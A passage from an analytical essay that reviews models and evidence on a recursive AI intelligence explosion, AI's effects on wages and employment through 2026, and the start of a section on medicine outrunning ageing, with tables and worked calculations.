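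If every round of improvement takes the same time, A cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a limited number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose each round adds A² to A, a rule that would give a hyperbola in the continuous equation. Starting from 10, with one round a year, A reaches 110 after one year, 12,210 after two and about 149 million after three, but it remains finite in every year.

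Ord proves that a singularity, in which A reaches infinity in a finite time, occurs if and only if A grows past every limit and the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Faster growth in A cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. He compares two loops to illustrate this. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first round, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. No singularity follows, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. In the second loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity after about 100 times the length of the first round.

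Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can cut the time each improvement loop takes to near zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to stop producing gains unless the slow ones speed up too.

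He therefore thinks an explosion would most likely go through several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research, then grows faster than exponentially as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can shrink no further, growth settles into a very fast exponential instead of heading for infinity, and it eventually flattens against some limit in chips, data or algorithms. Li and colleagues reach a compatible result with a different model, in which any fixed delay between an improvement and its use prevents infinite growth.

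Ord's result has little bearing on safety or on how strange the future might be. If AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, but the shape of the curve would not change. The result also makes an explosion harder to recognise, because monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% look like the approach to a singularity, but that pattern could continue forever without reaching one.

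### Tasks that still need people

The simple equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

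Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI does a share a of the tasks and people do the rest. A number s, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Even if AI's output on its tasks were unlimited, total research output could rise by at most a factor of (1 − a)^(−1/(1−s)).

With s = 0.5, the formula multiplies two equal effects. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks. The human researchers move to the other half and put twice as much work into each, which doubles output. The automated tasks also stop slowing down the rest, which doubles output again, so the ceiling is four times the original output. When AI does 90% of the tasks, each effect gives a factor of ten and the ceiling is 100 times the original output. The table also includes s = 0, where tasks cannot replace each other at all, and s = 0.61, Tadepalli's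 baseline.

| Share of tasks AI can do | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | About 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 134,000 times |

Research gets near these ceilings only if AI labour is abundant, but a fixed stock of computing power leaves less for each task as AI takes on more of them. Tadepalli concludes that an explosion driven by software alone, with no extra chips or people, requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough (capability) and each unit of computing to yield ever more AI work (efficiency). Rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

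Each front has a returns ratio, similar to λ divided by β in the simpler model. The ratio is the number of times the relevant quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and an explosion occurs only if both ratios exceed 1.

For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting from 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still required people. The resulting ratio is 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). The ratio for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

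Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. A self-sustaining explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency lagged. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and old to support one.

The rate at which AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Published estimates of this rate range from about 9% to more than 200% a year. All the other inputs together account for 24% of the uncertainty, and the rest comes from the way the inputs combine. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth had one.

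The model's gaps could bias its results in either direction. It leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion that the simulations allow. It also leaves out AI that automates research completely, and it counts AI with better judgement than the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency. Either kind of AI could produce an explosion that the simulations miss.

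### Objections to runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that growth in intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Steady exponential growth would hardly count, since even intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. By contrast, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold gain shortly before the eighteenth month and then becomes infinite. Thorstad considers such claims so unlikely at the outset that only very strong evidence could make them credible.

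His main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. Regulators in the United States approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in much more labour and capital.

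The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they appear. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which required an eighteenfold increase in research effort, or about four doublings. If AI had done the research and its workforce had doubled whenever the chips did, that workforce would have grown far more than the task required. The feedback depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the parameter β already accounts for that difficulty. The record for drugs is more damaging to the forecasts, because a new drug does not create new drug researchers.

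Factories, capital and the physical limits of chips remain obstacles in the hardware case. In software, the estimates are so close to the threshold that Thorstad's scepticism is reasonable, but he is too confident. He wrote that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, which is hard to reconcile with Tadepalli's simulations, half of which produced an explosion.

Bostrom defended his model by suggesting that AI's intelligence has been doubling every 18 months, which would mean that improving it gets easier as it becomes more capable. Thorstad replies in an online *Summary* of his paper that fifty years of exponential gains in hardware have produced much slower gains in intelligence, so improvement has been getting harder. He also asks what notion of intelligence could make sense of the claim that AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in half a century.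 Bostrom's inference needs such a notion, but Tadepalli's calculation avoids the problem by counting tasks and computing costs.

The computer scientist Walsh (2016) also doubts runaway self-improvement in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of it painfully themselves. Several of his arguments overlap with Thorstad's or with Chalmers's list of obstacles. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, he notes, endless self-improvement never more than doubles the original intelligence. He adds that intelligence may have limits, and that no computer, however fast, can solve certain classes of problem. The limits on computation are real, but AI research mostly needs good approximations, and nothing suggests that its useful problems are unsolvable.

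Walsh also asks why human-level intelligence should be the tipping point, when it is only one point on a scale that starts with cockroaches. Good's argument does not depend on that threshold. Chalmers noted that the process could start with a system far below human level overall, as long as it could design its own improvements. An AI that is excellent at AI research but poor at many other things would be enough.

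Walsh considered one of the strongest objections to be that skill at a task differs from the ability to get better at learning. He pointed out that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning. People had made every improvement to the algorithms through their own hard work. This was a fair description when he wrote it, but ten years later AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, so the objection now depends on how well they do it.

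### How well AI does AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, tested how well AI can judge which experiments to run, the part of AI research that seemed hardest to automate. It used eight open-ended tasks typical of work at leading AI companies, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. The standard for each task was the best human attempt, from a pool of 24 experts who had the same coding agent and budget.

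The score is a multiplier on computing time, so an AI that matches the expert's result in half the time scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

A different measure from the same runs shows no such acceleration. The quality of a model's final result relative to the expert's, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The latest models therefore match the expert's result much sooner, but their lead in final quality is growing at the same rate as before. The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, whereas much research is hard to check and gives slow feedback.

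They fed their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate its own development. The model's estimated chance of a runaway driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that eight small tasks represent frontier research and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

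Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same fields later published. The proposals reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same earlier work and 18% at matching the ideas. The agents were better at finding a promising direction than at turning it into a concrete approach. The test measures agreement with people, so an AI with better ideas than theirs would also score badly. It is more telling that groups of agents up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level. This matters for λ because copies that keep proposing similar things add less and less.

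METR's time horizon has a different weakness, because a model could reach an infinite horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Ord compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite if the machine is perfectly reliable. A model with an infinite horizon would complete every task of the kind METR tests, but these are mostly routine professional work on a computer. The current tasks also take humans at most 16 hours, so they cannot measure horizons much longer than that.

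The companies' own figures are the closest to the real process but the hardest to interpret. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday by mid-August, according to Li and colleagues. The figure counts running time and does not measure how much of the output was useful. OpenAI noted that growth in computing power confuses the comparison and that human steering still matters. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic staff sorted the company's model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but the company published only totals. Nobody outside the laboratories can yet use such data to estimate r.

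### Slowing the loop on purpose

Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a decision not to create one. Hutter agreed, but did not think such a decision very likely. When Chalmers discussed the matter at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff expected the United States to go ahead, because otherwise a rival would get there first.

The clearest attempt so far to slow AI development came on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting AI to behave as its developers intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the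 meantime, and the decision does not bind its competitors.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. A fixed wait would set a minimum time between generations, which by Ord's proof would rule out infinite growth for as long as the company kept to it. But 14 days is short compared with the months that a training run takes, and that wait alone would still allow 26 generations a year.

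Tadepalli suggests a different target, efficiency gains. Limiting them would slow the loop more reliably than limiting what AI can do, because efficiency is the weaker of the two ratios in 80% of the simulations. At the baseline estimate, lowering the efficiency ratio by about 6% would prevent a self-sustaining explosion. But published estimates of efficiency progress differ more than tenfold, so a regulator could not yet tell whether such a limit had worked.

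## The end of paid work

AI that improves itself would transform one industry, but the forecast that nobody will need a job covers every occupation. That forecast combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false: machines can do every task that people now do for pay, employers use machines for all of those tasks, and people no longer need wages to live.

In November 2025 Elon Musk said that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. In September 2026 he made a much weaker prediction, that jobs would change rather than vanish. Both could be right if the later prediction covers only the next few years. Machines change a job as soon as they take over some of its tasks, but people would need another source of income before work became optional.

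### What each claim requires

A machine that can do every task must lift a patient, rewire a house and comfort a child, as well as write reports. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, defines AGI this broadly, as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any useful work. He assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a physical task needs, and that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available and never tires.

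Employers will still use people where machines cost more. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations per second in 2023. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18, so those computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, and if total computing doubled every year, it would take 15 to 22 years to match them all. Efficient software could shorten that considerably, since an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job. Laws and customs could also keep people in some posts, such as judge or priest, long after a machine could fill them.

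The third claim, that AI will sustain humankind, concerns income and depends on politics as much as on technology. Pensioners already live without wages in an economy that needs workers. Whether AI supports everyone would also depend on who owns the machines and whether governments pay everyone a high income.

### Why automation has raised wages so far

Economists analyse automation by treating a job as a set of tasks. A nurse keeps records, gives injections, lifts patients and talks to their families. If record-keeping fills half the day and software takes it over, the same nurse can care for twice as many patients. The hospital gets more from each hour of the nurse's time and can afford to pay more for it. If there are too few patients to keep all the nurses busy, the hospital employs fewer nurses and the others look for different work.

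Machines have taken over human work many times. About 40% of American workers worked in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, yet wages rose enormously because machines made food cheap and former farm workers moved to tasks machines could not do. Some of those tasks were new. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

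Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put the process into a model. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine would need to do them, and suppose that progress in AI moves a threshold up the ranking. Machines or people can do the tasks below the threshold, and only people can do those above it. As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, doing more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. With their main settings, output is

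Y = A ÷ [a²/K + (1 − a)²/L]

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is overall productivity. The wage is whatever one more worker would add to output. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of all income. The table applies their formula with a fixed stock of machines and workers, and sets wages and output at that starting point to 100.

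| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 23 |
| 20% | 54 | 36 |
| 40% | 82 | 59 |
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 83 | 119 |
| 80% | 44 | 131 |
| 82% to 100% | 36 | 131 |

Wages nearly triple as automation rises from zero to the starting point. They peak when about 58% of tasks are automated and then fall, although output keeps growing for a while. Wages fall because displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks, where each adds less and less. By 82%, the crowding is so severe that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

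Investment in machines, by contrast, can raise wages. If the economy doubles its stock of machines while they can do 61% of tasks, the wage rises by 46%, because people are now the scarce input. If automation spreads to 70% of tasks over the same period, the wage ends up 56% above its starting level. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which makes workers less scarce, and the building of machines, which makes them scarcer. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 36 however many machines there are, because people are no longer scarce for any work.

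New occupations don't change this result. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job usually recombines old basic tasks. Prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems) was a new occupation, but it combines the old tasks of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. It protects workers only as long as machines do at least one of those tasks badly.

They simulate four futures. For the two that reach AGI, they base the dates on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

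| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year, never to zero | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink suddenly, but many difficult ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

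In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover because the economy eventually builds enough machines to make labor scarce again, but a decade of very low pay would still be a disaster for those who lived through it.

Korinek and Suh also model an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. Even in their most favorable scenario, business as usual, wages then peak after about ten years and collapse after about 25, because the shortage of materials slows the building of machines while automation continues.

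### The most a person could earn

When a machine can do a job, no employer has reason to pay a person more than the machine costs for the same work. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $38 an hour, about the average American wage, and an AI system can do an hour of that work for 50 cents. The bookkeeper could try driving, but a machine does that for $6 an hour. A robot that nurses patients costs $25 an hour, so the most the former bookkeeper can earn is $25, by nursing. If the robot's cost falls to $5, driving pays best, at $6.

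Restrepo proves a general version of this. Under his assumptions, wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace a person in the hardest task that person can do. He concludes that machines eventually do all "bottleneck" work, meaning work essential to growth, such as producing food and energy. Some other work may stay with people, perhaps hospitality or live performance, but it pays less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

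In Restrepo's model, the wage settles at a constant quantity of goods rather than falling to zero, while output keeps growing with computing power. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. A low money wage can still buy a great deal if machines also make goods cheaply. Restrepo cites a long-run limit of 10^54 operations per second for all computing, of which the brains of everyone alive would contribute less than one part in 10^26.

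Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If they did not, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AGI and earn the old wages using the old methods. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computers doing any work. In the table above, the wage at 100% automation also equals the wage at 0%, so workers can be no worse off than they would have been with no automation and still earn about a third of what they earn now. Restrepo's argument also requires people and computing to be the only scarce resources, since workers in the zone would otherwise have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy.

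### Comparative advantage and the fate of the horse

A common objection to forecasts that paid work will end relies on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. By analogy, people would keep their jobs even if machines were better at every job, because the machines would be used where their advantage was greatest.

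Suppose an hour of AI time produces drug research worth $200, and the same AI writes letters ten times as fast as a person. The AI would need six minutes to write what a person writes in an hour, and in that time it could have produced $20 worth of research. A company would therefore pay a person up to $20 an hour to write letters, even though the AI is better at both jobs. This holds as long as AI time stays that scarce. If companies build so many chips that another hour of AI time adds only $10 worth of research, they would pay the letter-writer at most $1 an hour.

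Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people will have something worth doing, but not that they can live on the pay. Trading partners in Ricardo's example also have fixed populations, whereas a company can make as many copies of an AI as it can afford chips to run. Restrepo adds that specialisation breaks down when growth depends on both the work done by AI and the work left to people. If AI did all the research and people grew all the food, research would multiply while the harvest stayed the same, and the economy would soon need machines on the farms as well.

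In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1960, and would have had a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

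The comparison with horses is sound for wages but misleading about how people would live. Horses had few skills and could not retrain for office work. They also owned nothing and could not vote. Workers whose labour had lost its value might still have savings, shares in the companies that own the machines, and governments that answered to them.

### Whether full automation would make growth explode

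Forecasters who expect abundance usually assume that full automation would speed up growth enormously, because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. At the starting point of Korinek and Suh's model, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 21%, since there are no extra people for the tasks not yet automated. After full automation, the same doubling raises output by 82%, and by nearly 100% once human work is a negligible part of the total. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can reinvest its output in more machines.

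In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study the risks and benefits of AI that can do all paid work. They expect people to find jobs only while human labour is cheaper than machines, and they think machines must eventually become cheaper. They also expect economic growth to rise towards 20% to 30% a year, their figure for the historical growth of computing power, assuming that shortages of energy and other equipment do not get in the way.

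In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, gave explosive growth its usual definition, a rise in world output of more than 30% a year, which is roughly ten times the recent rate. He found it plausible this century if AI can replace people throughout production and research. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they warned against high confidence, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how quickly physical production could expand.

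Korinek and Suh's simulations reach growth of 18% a year after full automation. This figure depends almost entirely on the model's assumptions that each machine produces half its own value in output every year and that a tenth of the machines wear out. Because machines are so profitable, households choose to invest 56% of output, and the growth rate is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18. The world currently invests about a quarter of its output. At 26%, the same formula gives growth of 3%, even with every job automated. People might well save more if machines paid such high returns, but full automation alone does not produce explosive growth.

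Technology might also improve faster if machines did the research. Restrepo finds that output would then grow faster than computing power, and about twice as fast if his measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find is near 1. He finds no explosion because his model assumes that computing power grows steadily. In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy can reinvest its growing output in more machines, which makes infinite output in finite time possible. Even Restrepo's economy could be explosive by Davidson's definition, since 20% annual growth in computing power could support 40% growth in output.

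#### Nordhaus's test

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity. He argued that the outcome depends mainly on whether information technology can replace other inputs or only complements them. If it replaces them, cheap computing should make up a growing share of the economy, and growth should accelerate. If it only complements them, the other inputs run short and computing's share shrinks. Nordhaus tested several predictions of the first case against American data. Capital's share of income was rising, as was information technology's share of capital, but most of the other predictions failed, including accelerating productivity. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

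The figures for 2026 are similarly mixed. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that labour's share of output in the American non-farm business sector was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. On a different measure, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported that workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income, and that 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which they receive less than half. The task model predicts such a fall as the economy approaches full automation, but the fall is weak evidence for the model, because labour's share has been declining since about 1970 for reasons that include globalisation and weaker unions.

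Productivity gives less support. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but this improvement only returns growth to about its average since 1947. Even in the strong third quarter, the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, on the revised estimate quoted in Hot Air's *Gulp* (2026), which is far below 30%.

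#### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, expects AI to raise productivity by only about 0.7% in total over a decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that AI could help with about 20% of the economy's tasks, that companies would find it profitable to use in 23% of those cases within ten years, and that it would cut costs there by about 14%. He multiplies these three figures to get the total gain.

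Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023 and now look too low, but higher ones don't produce explosive growth either. If companies used AI for the full 20% of tasks and cut costs by half, productivity would rise by 10% over the decade, or about 1% a year. His method adds up savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out what Davidson has in mind, which is machines that discover new technologies or build more machines. It works well while AI does a limited set of tasks, whereas Davidson's approach applies only if AI can do nearly all of them.

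### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The best-known earlier forecast of a life with little work is John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week.

With four years left in Keynes's forecast, incomes have grown as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less. Output per person in the United States is about seven times what it was in 1930. The average working week in American companies was 34.4 hours in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, while full-time industrial workers worked roughly 48 hours a week when Keynes wrote. The weekly average understates the fall in hours over a lifetime, because people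 now start work later and spend many more years in retirement.

At today's productivity, an American could produce the average income of 1930 by working about five hours a week. Hardly anyone chooses to work so little. People wanted more goods, better housing and longer schooling for their children. They also want to keep up with their neighbours, a kind of need that Keynes suspected might have no limit. The third claim, that people no longer need wages, is therefore hard to define. If the standard of a decent life keeps rising with output, cheap goods alone may never lead people to stop working.

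### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

Work shows no sign yet of ending in the United States, which has the most detailed data. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October, according to The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026).

But hiring is weak. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and had added an average of 70,000 a month during the year, compared with 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). A shrinking workforce explains much of this. Older workers are retiring and immigration has fallen, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. These trends also make the unemployment rate a poor measure of automation, because it does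 not count people who stop looking for work. Average hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so it bought slightly less, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

White-collar work shows more strain. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the country has an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would imply. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate comes from researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, who found that companies were hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers. They caution that high interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

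#### Young workers

The most careful evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%.

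The pattern fits the task model well, since the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at written knowledge and weaker at what people learn through experience, and that written knowledge is mostly what a new graduate has to offer.

They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, part of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chandar, one of the three, that found no systematic difference between exposed and less exposed occupations in government survey data.

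The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes it harder to train junior staff. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained falling entry-level employment in four countries better than AI did. The two explanations are difficult to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can do (a correlation of 0.7). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for remote work, and that remote work doesn't explain why the losses cluster where AI replaces tasks. Their second point is stronger, because only the AI explanation predicts that pattern.

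Other figures for new workers conflict. Job advertisements for entry-level posts fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior posts rose 14.7%, according to data in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Yet employers surveyed that spring planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before. In June, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

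If AI is the cause, the long-run danger may be greater than it appears from the numbers, because the junior jobs now disappearing are where experienced workers learned the skills that AI still lacks.

### Robots and physical work

Physical work is the largest gap in the case for full automation, because somebody has to build a robot for each place that needs one. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, fewer than one for every 700 workers in the world. Most of them repeat a fixed set of movements in a factory. Humanoid robots, which manufacturers hope will do a wider range of jobs, are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 shipped in 2025.

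The stock of industrial robots grew by about 9% in 2024. At that rate it would take more than 60 years to reach one billion, compared with less than eight if it doubled every year. Forecasts of a rapid end to physical work therefore depend on robots that build robots, as Altman envisages. No factory is yet close to building its own replacements without people.

Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find effortless, such as seeing and walking over rough ground, require enormous computation, while arithmetic requires almost none. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's model of the economy by making physical tasks more expensive to automate than mental ones. People can then keep some physical work, and a share of national income, however much computing power grows. Restrepo's own conclusion holds again if the cost of physical automation falls far enough.

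For now, AI is creating some physical work. In November 2026, American factories added 13,000 jobs and construction companies added 8,000, although total employment fell. The Los Angeles Times attributes the growth in such hiring to investment in AI. This is an example of the task model, in which cheap machine thinking makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

### AI as a normal technology

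Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most influential case against a sudden end to work in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into useful products, persuading people to adopt those products, and reorganising work around them. Each stage takes time, and progress at one does not necessarily speed up the next.

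Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs to suit small motors on every machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI, much as industrial workers moved from manual labour to operating machines.

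The events of 2026 give this view its best support so far. AI has advanced very quickly, yet unemployment is low and productivity growth is ordinary. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% said a year later that it had. If AI's abilities quickly led to job losses, there should have been more of them by now. Some companies also fit the prediction about new kinds of work. Bartesian, a Chicago maker of cocktail machines, has cut senior executives from half its staff to a tenth over five years and hires junior employees to manage its AI tools, the Los Angeles Times reported.

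Developments in the same year also weakened two parts of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will keep the advantage in judgement needed to direct and check AI. But in the P-Zero Research tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 human experts. The comparison with electricity is also less reassuring now that AI agents can use a computer as an employee does. A company can give an agent a login and a list of duties without rebuilding its offices, and agents can do part of the reorganising. The widening gap for young workers may be an early result of this.

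Growiec and Prettner argue that companies that keep people in charge of decisions will lose to faster rivals that do not, even if every manager would prefer to keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that law and liability often slow such competition, as they do in medicine and aviation, and that a company is unlikely to hand over control to a system whose mistakes could bankrupt it. The outcome will probably differ by industry, since an advertising agency has much less to fear from an AI's mistakes than a hospital does.

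Narayanan and Kapoor make a much stronger case about the pace of change than about its outcome. If AI takes forty years to spread through the economy, as electricity did, someone who started work at 22 in 2026 would be 62 when it finished. That person could have a full career in changing jobs and still see the end of paid work.

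## Outrunning ageing with medicine

Whether people can stop dying of old age depends on how fast their risk of death rises with age and how fast medicine lowers it. Demographers have measured both rates for generations, so this forecast can be tested numerically, unlike the forecast that work will end.

### The speed medicine would need

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's yearly risk of death rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. This pattern, the Gompertz law, still holds. In rich countries the risk doubles about every eight years, so a 1% risk at age 60 would become about 2% at 68, 4% at 76 and 8% at 84.

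Let m be a person's risk of death today. Without medical progress, the risk after t years is m × e^(bt), where b measures how fast risk rises with age. A doubling every eight years gives b = ln 2 ÷ 8, or about 0.087, which is a rise of 9% a year. Now suppose medicine cuts the risk at every age by a factor of e^(−p) each calendar year. The person ages while medicine improves, so both effects apply:

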